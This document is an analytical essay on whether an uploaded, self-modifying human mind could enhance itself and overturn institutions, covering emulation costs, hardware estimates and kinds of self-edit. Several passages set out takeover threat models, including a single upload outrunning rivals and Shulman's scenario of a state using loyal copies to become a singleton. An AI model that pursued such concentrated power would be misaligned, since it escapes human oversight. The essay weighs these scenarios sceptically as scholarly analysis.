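# Would a self-modifying human upload rapidly enhance itself and overturn economic and political institutions?

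## What is the claim about a self-modifying upload?

An upload is a particular person's mind running as software, which engineers would make by copying the structure and function of that person's brain. Nobody has made one. Some writers expect that an upload able to edit its own program would make itself more capable, use that ability to find further improvements, and soon outgrow the firms, markets, courts and governments around it. Others accept that uploads are possible but doubt nearly every later step.

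The technique is called brain emulation. The news article *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who describes it as a way to get software intelligence by copying how a biological nervous system functions. The economist Robin Hanson set out the steps earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Researchers would learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state as they interact. They would then take one real brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to given inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, so long as she understands the language.

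The test is how the upload behaves, over days and years as well as seconds. An emulation whose connections never change would fail because it could not learn or form lasting memories, which would also make it a poor candidate for redesigning itself. Whether an upload would be conscious is a separate dispute. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it aside for this purpose, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they felt anything.

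### Running faster, being copied, editing oneself

Discussions of uploads often run together three powers that have different sources and different limits.

An upload running on faster hardware experiences more hours than pass on the clock, and the ratio is its speed-up. Hanson works through an example with a speed-up of about 260, assuming nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. At that rate, an upload would do about eight and a half months of thinking in one day. The speed-up doesn't improve the quality of that thinking, so a mediocre mathematician would still produce mediocre mathematics, only faster.

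An upload can be copied because it is software. Reading out its state and writing it into a second machine produces two identical minds, which diverge as their experiences differ. The saved state of one trained person can serve as a template for any number of workers who need no schooling. The gains from speed and copying multiply. In an exchange included in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a million copies working for a month at a thousandfold speed-up, which comes to roughly 83 million years of thought. Speed and copying also compete for hardware, since running one mind a thousand times faster takes about as much computing as running a thousand minds at ordinary speed.

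Self-modification is any deliberate change an upload makes to its own program. It might produce thoughts that the original person could never have had in any amount of time. Unlike speeding up or copying an upload, it depends on somebody knowing how the mind works.

Chalmers draws similar lines. He counts a gain in speed alone as no gain in intelligence, and he separates an intelligence explosion (self-improvement in which each gain makes the next arrive sooner) from a speed explosion and a population explosion. The speed explosion has simple arithmetic, which he takes from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that artificial minds do the work of designing computers, and that two years of that work, as the minds experience it, double computing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the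 series closes:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Chalmers says that physics rules out the infinite speed at the end of the series, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate. Also, nobody in the example edits a mind. Because hardware alone can produce what looks like an explosion, evidence for a speed explosion is not evidence that minds can improve themselves.

### What "fully modifiable" means

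An upload could have more or less power to change its own program, with "fully modifiable" at the top of the scale.

The lowest level is reading one's own state. Hanson thought it reasonable to expect that upload brains would have extra wiring for reading and writing their state, and this access takes little extra work when the mind is already a program. Interpreting the state is harder. At the next level, an upload adjusts existing settings, such as the strength of a simulated brain chemical. The "digital nootropics" that Shulman mentions in Hanson and Yudkowsky presumably belong here. Trial and error can achieve something at this level, because a saved copy makes a bad change reversible.

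Adding parts, such as a larger working memory or a new module wired into the old tissue, is harder. Evolution is a loose precedent, since Hanson observes that it mostly left the brain's old systems alone and wrapped new modules around them. Redesigning the whole mind, including how it learns and what it wants, is hardest. An upload would need something like a complete theory of its own mind to do this, and the result might retain little of the person whose brain was scanned.

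At every level of self-modification, being allowed to make a change is different from knowing how to make it. An upload could have the right to change every line of itself without knowing which lines to change. Hanson's porting comparison implies that the first uploads would start in this position, with full access to a program that nobody wrote and nobody fully understands. It matters which level a writer means by saying that an upload "can modify itself", because the easy levels make the hard ones seem more plausible than they should.

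### How the idea developed

The statistician I. J. Good made the underlying argument in 1965, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The passage is about machines that people design and does not mention uploads.

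Hanson's 1994 essay considered uploads but not self-improvement. He assumed that the brain would remain poorly understood, and he expected people in a world with uploads to keep roughly the motives and abilities they have now. The upheaval he described comes from copying. Uploads multiply as fast as factories can build their brains and bodies, wages fall, and natural selection acts on human values. The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the scenario as a dismal, elitist utopia in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. In the debate between them that followed in 2006, Hanson corrected a misreading that is still common, saying his main argument was that uploads would cost much less than people, not that they would be more capable.

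In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the technical report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. It became the field's reference document, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). That November Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman argued on the blog Overcoming Bias over whether the first project to succeed could dominate everyone else. Hanson expected secrets to leak and competition to be fierce, Shulman thought a state with loyal copies might take over, and Yudkowsky doubted that ordinary human intelligence could do much to modify a brain. In 2010 Chalmers put Good's reasoning into numbered premises and used brain emulation as one argument that human-level machine intelligence will come.

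*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, contains the boldest version of the claim. It describes an uploaded human as very powerful, because its thinking is fast and self-modified, but disconnected from humanity. In the discussion below the essay, its author writes that even the first upload could quickly raise its own intelligence by modifying itself. He presents this as an assumption of the plan he is discussing, which depends heavily on it. The purpose of the essay itself is to warn that partial emulations would feed dangerous AI research long before a whole one existed.

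### The argument in five premises

Laid out so that each step can fail by itself, the claim runs as follows.

1. People can make a working upload.
2. The upload can find edits that improve it.
3. The gains compound, so that each improvement makes the next come sooner.
4. Whoever has the upload stays ahead of rivals.
5. Ability turns into economic and political power faster than institutions respond.

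The first three premises correspond roughly to the ones Chalmers calls equivalence, extension and amplification. In his version, machines reach human level, then pass the best human, then go as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. He concludes that superintelligence will exist, but leaves open who holds it and what happens to governments. He also sets aside "defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention. That is reasonable for a philosopher asking what is possible, but active prevention is a large part of any question about institutions, and premise 5 brings it back in.

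The rest of the argument depends on premise 1. Chalmers supports it by saying that the brain is a machine and that people will in time be able to emulate this machine. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, finds emulation at best no more compelling than other far-flung routes to superintelligence. One informed author's estimate, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, is that the first human brain will plausibly be running on a computer within a few decades, but not within a few years. Premise 1 could also come true too late to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo, judges that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, premise 4 fails, because the upload would be behind AI before it made any changes to itself.

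Premise 2 borrows an argument from Good that fails, or at least needs repair, when applied to uploads. As Chalmers restates it, a machine more intelligent than humans designs machines better than humans do, so if humans designed it, it can design something better than itself. But an upload's makers copy a mind that evolution built rather than design one, and an upload as clever as its makers inherits their ignorance of why that mind works. It might still learn, given enough speed, enough copies and a brain it can experiment on. Whether it would depends on how hard neuroscience is, which Good's argument does not settle. It is easier to believe a weaker form of the premise, that some edits might leave the thinking alone and let the program run on less computation. If even those edits run out quickly, the result is a large population of fast but otherwise ordinary people, a world that Yudkowsky,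 in Hanson and Yudkowsky, calls "just more of the same but faster".

If the edits exist but do not compound, an upload might double its abilities in a year and then stall, because the easy improvements come first and the later ones take more work than its added ability can make up for. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson expects this pattern. The stalled upload could still be the most capable mind alive, but its lead would not keep growing, and everyone else would have time to study it.

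Premise 4 is about the upload's rivals, which include its own copies, since they may not agree with it for long. If the premise is false, no one takes over. Instead, several projects improve their uploads side by side, each copying the others' best ideas. Hanson found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. Society might still change as much as it would after a takeover.

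The last premise compares how fast an upload's ability turns into power with how fast institutions respond, and it could be false for either of two reasons. Ability may turn into power slowly, since an upload needs computers, electricity, customers and people to do physical work. Hanson also allowed months or years for regulators to approve uploads and for people to accept them. Or institutions may respond fast. Shulman thought that a government that learned of a private project with cheap uploads would use national security law to seize it. The premise would then be false of the firm, but the government would have the uploads.

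### Three different conclusions

"Uploads will overturn our institutions" can mean at least three things, and they need different premises.

| Conclusion | Power it mainly rests on | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One upload takes over | Self-modification | All five, with 4 holding for a single mind |
| A group or state using uploads takes over | Copying and speed | 1, 4 and 5; 2 and 3 help, even if the edits only cut running costs |
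| Uploads transform society with nobody in control | Copying | 1, with uploads cheaper than human workers, and 5 |

A takeover by a single upload is the most dramatic conclusion and the least secure. The upload would have to improve itself, keep improving, and stay ahead of everyone who could switch it off, copy it or build another. All five premises have to be true, so the conclusion is less probable than any one of them.

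Shulman's scenario in Hanson and Yudkowsky involves less self-modification and depends mainly on making millions of copies of loyal, capable people. A country that controls a large share of the world's computers scans a few people chosen for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests copies exhaustively, runs the reliable ones in large numbers, and restores them from saved states before their values can drift. The copies do research, improve the emulation program, watch the population and operate military robots. The country becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival anywhere. Hanson thought such loyalty unlikely and told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants".

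In the third outcome, no one takes over, and changes in the economy overturn existing institutions. Hanson's 1994 essay describes this outcome, which doesn't require any upload to be smarter than the person it was copied from. Hanson and Hughes disagreed partly about whether "nobody in control" is the right description. Hughes pictured most uploads working for subsistence under a few very rich ones. Hanson replied that his scenario was consistent with high or low inequality and that he did not predict such an elite. Self-modification would make inequality a greater worry. One reader who replied to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warned that power would concentrate in the most amplified uploads, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

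If secrets leak and competitors catch up within a year, a single upload or state has little chance of ruling the world. But the same leaks would also spread cheap uploads to every industry that could use them, and according to Hanson, the uploads and their owners would soon dominate the world economy.

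## What would the first human upload be able to do, and what would it cost to run?

The steps Hanson listed in 1994 amount to two jobs. Engineers would have to scan a particular brain and learn the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience, a step that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls functionalization. A scan alone would give them a very detailed map of a dead brain. They could build a brain from the rules alone, but it would not be a copy of any particular person's.

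Every new upload needs a new scan, but working out the rules is probably closer to a one-time expense, because most of the differences between people's brains seem to lie in the wiring.

### Scanning

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons joined by about 170 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Telling one synapse from the next requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, which no known method can achieve in a living brain. The scan would therefore destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it up and image every piece under a microscope.

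Electron microscopes show synapses clearly, but they are slow and miss most of the chemistry, such as which receptor proteins sit at a synapse. The memo's estimate for imaging one human brain is 190,000 microscope-years, at a cost on the order of $100 billion. That may be low. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the newest machines, and scaling to a human brain gives about half a million microscope-years.

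In the main alternative, expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it sixteen-fold or more, so that a light microscope can pick out synapses and stains can label particular proteins. At the speed demonstrated so far, this would be even slower. The memo reduces the total to 16,000 microscope-years, and the cost to perhaps $4 billion, by assuming that the fast optics of one existing system will work with the fine-grained sample preparation of another, though nobody has yet combined them.

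Software then has to trace each neuron through the images. In the largest human sample so far, experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours of work. Tracing is the part of the job that is improving fastest, though. Recent AI methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, so tracing may soon cost no more than the imaging.

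### From worm to human

The 2025 report covers five species. Larval zebrafish, the one left out of the table below, are roughly level with flies.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in several individuals | Crawls in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole adult brain | Predicts activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
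| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks with guessed wiring |

Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that mapping a brain's wiring is not the hard part of emulating it. Biologists published the worm's wiring map in 1986, and four decades later nobody has a faithful emulation. A recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl by connecting simulated neurons to a simulated body and surroundings, but it cannot learn to approach smells associated with food, as a real worm does. Progress has been slow partly because the wiring map doesn't fully predict how signals travel. When researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the predicted routes, because neurons also influence each other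 by releasing chemicals away from the synapses. Researchers have also never recorded all of a worm's neurons at once, and the best recordings capture about half.

The most encouraging result comes from the fly. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons with the real connections between them. They tuned only one number, a strength shared by all synapses. Then they switched on groups of simulated taste and touch neurons and watched which others responded. Of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, 91% were right. But the predictions mostly concern two circuits that biologists already understood well. The simulated neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, and the model leaves out most of the chemical signals that shift a brain between states such as hunger and sleep.

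Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex holding about 120,000 neurons, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Recording neurons' activity is a bigger obstacle than mapping them. Light scatters in brain tissue, so optical recordings can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Mouse modellers will have to infer what most neurons do from how they look and which proteins they contain, whereas fly modellers can check their work against living neurons of almost any type. Nobody yet knows how to make that inference reliably, and modelling a human brain poses the same problem on a scale more than a thousand times larger.

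Human-sized brain simulations already exist, which can give a false impression of progress. The largest, by Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it matches some of the signals seen in brain scans. But its wiring comes from scans that divide the head into three-millimetre cubes, each containing a great many neurons, so its synapses don't correspond to those in any person's brain, and it has nobody's memories.

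None of this has changed much since the 2025 report. According to the 2026 memo, BAAIWorm is still the most advanced simulation of a whole animal.

### Why today's models cannot learn

The brain changes on several time scales. Neurons respond to a signal within milliseconds, and the equations for this are decades old and well tested. Synapses weaken with use and recover over seconds. Lasting changes in their strength develop over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new connections and removes old ones. The longer the time scale, the more molecular machinery is involved and the less anyone knows about it.

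Almost all current models include the first of these and perhaps the second. They are frozen emulations, meaning their connections never change. The two human-scale designs in the 2025 report are also frozen.

The missing rules are hard to measure because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Each sample yields one picture, so biologists can't watch particular synapses change over several hours in a working brain. The memo suggests growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, and killing them at different moments to read out their state. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed, and neurons in a dish may not change the way neurons in a brain do.

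Getting an upload's learning rules slightly wrong could matter a lot. Antidepressants, sedatives, lost sleep and a one-letter difference in a single protein all affect how people learn, remember or feel. By contrast, people who lose large pieces of brain to injury can often still talk and think. So an upload with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and drift over the following weeks. According to the memo, the result could quite possibly be somebody "effectively drunk or insane".

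A frozen emulation of a person might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, and could perhaps answer a question if the person had already known the answer. It could not seriously improve itself, because that would require studying its own program, trying a change, remembering what happened and building on the result. Written notes would help a little, as they help people with severe amnesia, but it would not remember writing them and could never turn them into skill. Outside engineers could improve it by editing it, but only at the speed at which they work.

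### When might a human upload exist?

In an Asimov Press article quoted in the memo, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about a billion dollars and come in the 2030s. He guesses that the first human one will cost tens of billions and come by the late 2040s. Both guesses assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it to the end of the century. The memo's author interprets Schons's goal as a frozen emulation of a generic human brain. If so, a working upload, who learns and is recognisably a particular person, would come later.

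According to the explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Anders Sandberg's median estimate for the arrival of whole brain emulation is 2064. Such estimates come from well-informed people, but they deserve limited confidence because nobody has managed the hardest step even for a worm.

AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, will probably come before the first human upload. The memo's author expects it within 20 years and most likely within 5 to 10, and the explainer reports that researchers tend to agree about the order. AGI would speed up work on uploads, but much of that work is physical, which limits the speedup. The memo allows 3 to 12 months for learning the rules, since neurons in a dish take up to three months to mature, then 2 to 4 months for testing on mice and 2 to 4 months for scanning a person. These steps mostly have to happen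 in sequence, so together they take 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. The author's summary is more cautious and allows several years.

Sources disagree about whether work on uploads would make AI arrive sooner still. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem would do so. The memo estimates that $100 million spent on emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. It supports this with a list of the main inventions in machine learning, few of which owe much to the study of brains. This is a fair point about the past, but emulation researchers would learn things about brains that nobody knew when those inventions were made.

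### What would an hour of thought cost?

The memo has the most detailed public estimate of the hardware needed to run an upload. It estimates that one upload running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The steps are worth checking because the author says that Anthropic's Claude helped extensively with the writing and the rough calculations, and mostly wrote the appendices, which contain the hardware estimate.

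1. Start with the more detailed of the two human-scale designs in the 2025 report. It divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses tire and recover. At human speed it needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 manages about 67 trillion a second on this kind of work, which means about 209,000 chips.
2. Add long-term learning, which roughly doubles both the calculation and the memory.
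3. Update each synapse only when a signal reaches it. The simulation moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, but a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, so at most steps most synapses have nothing to do. After overheads, this cuts the calculation 10 to 50 times.
4. Store the numbers less precisely, which doubles the speed of the chips and reduces the memory by about a third.

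Under the author's central assumptions, the calculation now needs about 10,000 chips. (The appendix gives 5,000, but it seems to count the gain from step 4 twice.) The difference does not affect the final figure, because memory has become the bottleneck. Storing the synapses takes about 3.5 petabytes, or about 40,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

That is the top of the range and the only figure that keeps all the synapses. The central estimate of 20,000 requires deleting the weakest synapses until the rest fit into about 2 petabytes, and the low estimate of 10,000 requires cutting them to 1 petabyte. Nobody has shown that a simulated brain would still work without the deleted synapses.

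*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website for the team's report, puts the memory needed for a human-scale simulation at 1 to 3 petabytes. That would take 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, which fits the memo's range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the memo starts from the same team's data and the team's memory figure leaves out long-term learning. The website also gives a requirement of about 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which would take around 150,000 H100s without the saving in step 3. The team expects that saving to be larger than the memo assumes, but warns that it shrinks in busy, densely connected networks and that the links between chips may become the main limit.

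No actual simulation comes close. Lu and colleagues simulated a simplified brain with fewer than a third of the synapses, using 14,012 chips that were older and had less memory than H100s. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 reflects how efficiently engineers might run one particular design. A larger uncertainty is whether that design has enough detail to reproduce a person. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom put the computing needed for a human brain anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations a second, depending on how much of the biology matters. The 2025 report still calls the requirement radically uncertain. If faithful behaviour requires simulating hundreds of compartments per neuron, the cost rises accordingly.

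If we use the central estimate anyway, the upload would need 20,000 chips. At the 2026 rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, an hour of thought would cost about $40,000. The memo compares this with a senior professional at $200 an hour, so the cost would have to fall 200-fold for the upload to compete. For an upload with all its synapses, it would have to fall about 400-fold.

Running the upload faster would reduce the cost of each hour of thought. The chips are needed mainly for their memory, so they have computing power to spare, and by the memo's estimate they could run the upload at up to five times human speed for the same rent. An hour of thought would then cost $8,000, or 40 times the professional's wage. That speed may be optimistic, because with the memo's own allowance for overheads, the chips would already be about half busy at human speed.

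How long a 200-fold fall would take depends more on memory than on calculating speed, and memory improves more slowly. In the 2025 report's comparison of two leading supercomputers, from 2004 and 2024, calculating speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory about 540-fold. At memory's rate, a 200-fold gain takes about 17 years, although the comparison covers whole machines and ignores their cost. Better software could shorten that time. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so the owner of the first upload would need a good reason to run that particular person instead.

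### What speed and copying add

Suppose that somebody does pay. Without editing anything in the upload's mind, its owner could speed it up, copy it and save it.

Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* sorts the advantages of digital minds into groups, including hardware, self-improvement and cooperation. Speed is a hardware advantage and copying is a cooperation advantage, and an upload could have both on its first day.

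Speed is useful for anything an upload can do alone, such as studying. At five times human speed, it could complete a four-year degree in under ten months. If the chips ran day and night, this would cost about $280 million at the memo's prices. That is too much to spend on one graduate, but the owner could save the graduate's state and start a thousand copies from it, which would reduce the cost of the degree to $280,000 a copy. The best use of an early upload might therefore be to train it in something difficult and then copy it as often as the hardware allows.

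An owner could also keep a template of a worker who is rested, fully briefed and in a good mood, start a copy for each task, and end the copy when the task is done. The copies might not put up with any of this, though, and they might not stay loyal to their owner.

Copies of an upload don't share what they learn after they separate. If a thousand copies each read a different book, they have to explain the books to each other in words, as ordinary colleagues do. A thousand copies of a good chemist would do a lot of chemistry, but they would be poor critics of each other's work because they start with the same gaps in knowledge and the same mistaken beliefs.

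At a thousandfold speed-up, an upload would do about 2.7 years of thinking in a day and finish a four-year degree in about a day and a half. The outside world would also seem a thousand times slower, so an hour's wait for a human colleague's reply would feel like nearly six weeks. A mathematician might tolerate this, but a biologist waiting for cells to grow would gain very little from the speed-up.

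### A million copies at a thousandfold speed-up

The memo's figures make it possible to cost Shulman's 2008 picture of a million copies at a thousandfold speed-up. Suppose that each takes 20,000 H100-equivalents at human speed, and that cost rises in proportion to speed. The total is

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 20,000 = 2 × 10¹³ H100-equivalents.

The memo uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Shulman's copies would need 500,000 times as many. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40 trillion an hour. All the AI hardware in the forecast could run about 2,000 uploads at human speed, and 1% of it could run about 20.

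It is also generous to assume that cost rises only in proportion to speed, because present hardware may not be able to run an upload a thousand times faster at any price. All the chips running an upload have to stay synchronized. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at a thousandfold speed-up each step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, during which light travels 30 metres. Sending a message from one chip to another and back takes about ten times as long as that step, and adding chips makes the problem worse. The limit might be less strict than this suggests, since signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds and the chips could exchange them less often. Even so, the memo's author doubts that uploads could reach ten times human speed on the 20,000 chips they need for memory.

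Hanson has suggested that uploads might gain "several orders of magnitude" in efficiency. The table below shows how different gains would change Shulman's scenario, based on the world's hardware at the end of 2026.

| Gain in efficiency | Shortfall for a million copies at a thousandfold speed-up | Uploads at human speed on all the world's AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000-fold | 2,000 |
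| 1,000-fold | 500-fold | 2 million |
| 10,000-fold | 50-fold | 20 million |
| 100,000-fold | 5-fold | 200 million |

Efficiency gains alone would close the gap only if "several" orders of magnitude meant nearly six. With three, the world's stock of AI chips would still have to grow 500-fold. In the forecast the memo uses, the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2027. If that rate somehow continued, closing the remaining gap would take about seven years, and one project would then need every AI chip in the world.

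A thousandfold gain from software might be possible. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second may be enough to match what the brain does, hundreds of times fewer than simulating its biology would take. But memory determines the number of chips, so software would have to reduce memory by the same factor. Cutting 2 petabytes a thousandfold would leave about a tenth of a bit for each synapse, and the memo estimates that describing one synapse takes about a hundred bits. A million copies of one person could perhaps share most of their wiring, because they start out identical. Otherwise, a gain this large would require replacing the simulated brain with a much smaller program that thinks the same thoughts, and nobody knows whether such a program exists for a whole person.

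If it did, an hour of an upload's thought would cost about $40, a fifth of what the senior professional charges. So uploads running at ordinary speed would be cheaper than the people they were copied from, even though the gain would still be 500 times too small for Shulman's million fast copies.

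## Could an upload redesign its own mind without damaging it?

The first upload would find it hard to edit its own mind. It would have to understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible, as Sotala points out in his 2012 survey. Programmers can write an AI to be easy to read and change, but nobody designed the brain that way, so an upload would have to rely more on trial and error.

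In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects most experimental changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. If so, the practical questions are how large the rare gains would be, how many failures would come with each one, and how long it would take to tell a gain from a failure.

### Adjusting settings

The easiest edit is the software equivalent of a drug. An engineer strengthens or weakens the effect of a simulated brain chemical, or makes the neurons in one area fire more readily, as brain stimulation does. She has to know which receptors the chemical acts on, and the emulation has to include those receptors, which most of today's models leave out. But she doesn't have to know why the change helps. She can also do things no doctor can, such as restricting the drug to one small region or withdrawing it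 instantly.

Evidence from people suggests that the gains would be small. No known drug or stimulator makes a healthy, rested adult of average ability brilliant. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, report that a short mental effort lowers blood glucose by about 5% and that raising blood glucose improves performance on demanding tasks. But an upload might gain nothing from extra fuel, because simulated neurons run short only if somebody programs the shortage. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, but nobody fully understands what sleep does for the brain, and Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about cutting it. An upload edited to go without sleep might work well for a week and then fail to retain what it had learned.

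Editing out tiredness also has an easier alternative, which is to start each short task with a new copy of a rested upload. Shulman thinks this might multiply an upload's output severalfold. The edit would be more useful on long jobs, where the worker has to keep what she learns along the way.

### Enlarging existing parts

Among people, brain size and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.4. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average therefore score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, or 6 IQ points. Enlarging an upload's brain by that much may add fewer points, because the correlation doesn't show that size causes the ability. Sotala notes that the same pattern appears among rats and across species. He suggests that a mind with more parallel computing power might have something like a larger working memory and could follow more trains of thought at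 once.

People with large brains have had them since childhood. An engineer who added neurons to an adult upload would have to decide what each one connects to, and neurons wired at random would mostly add noise. In a growing brain, these connections form through weeks of growth and years of learning, the processes that emulation researchers understand least. An upload with twice as much frontal cortex might need years to learn to use it, as a child does.

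An enlarged mind would also need more hardware. If doubling the brain doubles the memory it takes up, the owner could run two ordinary copies for the same money. The larger mind is therefore worth the cost only if it can do something that two copies working together can't, such as keeping all of a long proof in view at once.

Genetics gives the best evidence that better brains are possible. People differ widely in ability, partly because of their genes, although their brains follow the same general plan. Bostrom and colleagues think that relatively minor neurological changes, perhaps made by editing genes that children inherit, might greatly improve our mathematics and literacy. But many such genes act while the brain is growing. To copy their effect in an adult, engineers would have to find out what the genes had changed and rebuild the brain accordingly. Natural variation also shows only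 that brains can be as good as those of the most gifted people, and a project could reach that level by scanning one of them, without any editing.

### Attaching new modules

A mental module is a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information, such as faces, and is efficient because it exploits regularities in that information. Sotala describes a proposal by Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", which would do for computer programs what the visual cortex does for scenes. Just as people see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, an upload with a codic cortex would immediately see that two differently written programs carry out the same calculation.

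For decades, software has been far better than any person at particular tasks, such as arithmetic. An upload could use this software through a simulated screen and keyboard, without altering its brain. A built-in module would be worth adding only if it worked better than that. To build one that did, its designers would need to know how the surrounding brain represents a number or a line of code. They may have to work this out again for each person, since people's brains learn these representations through different experiences.

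The nearest evidence comes from prostheses. In 2012 Sotala reported that research was well under way on devices to replace the functions of the hippocampus, which helps form memories, and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. These devices support the idea that a brain can work with an artificial part. But because they are meant to restore a lost ability, they don't show how much a healthy brain would gain from an additional part.

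### Rewriting how the mind learns

Changing the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken could bring the largest gain, since it would affect everything the upload did afterwards. It also requires the most knowledge, because engineers would have to understand the combined effect of all the rules, which the brain depends on to keep old memories while forming new ones.

Research on drugs, brain stimulation and brain size provides almost no evidence of how large this gain might be, so writers use examples from computing. On one benchmark for planning production, performance improved about 43 million times between 1988 and 2003, and Sotala cites a report to the US president that attributes a factor of roughly 43,000 of this to better algorithms. This shows how inefficient a working program can be. But the programmers had an exact statement of the problem and could check an answer at once,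 whereas nobody can state exactly what a person's learning rules are for.

### What evolution left undone

Easy improvements are probably rare, because evolution has been adjusting brains for hundreds of millions of years, and a simple change that made people much cleverer should already have spread. Bostrom and Sandberg turned this reasoning into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature*, and the 2021 chapter restates it as a challenge to anyone proposing an enhancement: if the change is so beneficial, why haven't we already evolved to be that way?

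Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution has not already made a beneficial change. A trade-off that suited hunter-gatherers may no longer suit us because conditions have changed. Evolution may have lacked a tool or material that engineers have. Or we may want something that evolution never selected for, since it favoured survival and reproduction and most people value other things too.

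Brain size is their example of a trade-off that has changed. The brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and 60% in newborns. A large head also had to fit through the birth canal, and a longer childhood was dangerous. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased these limits for people, and an upload would not face them at all, although a larger brain would need more computer memory. The need for vigilance has changed too. A forager who concentrated too deeply might not notice a predator, while an upload could safely give a page of mathematics its full attention.

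Of the four kinds of edit, the challenge favours larger brains, sharper focus and new modules. It counts most heavily against rewriting how the mind learns, because learning quickly and well would have helped our ancestors as much as it would help an upload. There may still be improvements that evolution could not reach by small steps. But Bostrom and colleagues warn against assuming this too readily, because evolution has often achieved by primitive means what engineers still can't.

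Passing the challenge doesn't make an edit safe. Some historians think that even medicine, which only tries to return people to normal, did more harm than good until about 1900. Unlike a patient, however, an upload could be restored from a saved copy if an edit went wrong.

### Testing an edit on a copy

Saved copies allow engineers to try edits they don't fully understand. A careful trial would go like this.

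1. Save the upload's state.
2. Start a number of copies from it, edit half of them and leave the rest alone.
3. Let both groups live and work for as long as harm might take to appear.
4. Have judges who don't know which copies are edited compare their work, health and character.
5. Keep the edit if the edited group does better. Otherwise discard it and go back to the saved state.

Shulman describes a similar procedure for education. A project would put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, use the most successful as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. He expects some of the resulting methods to work only for the person they were developed on.

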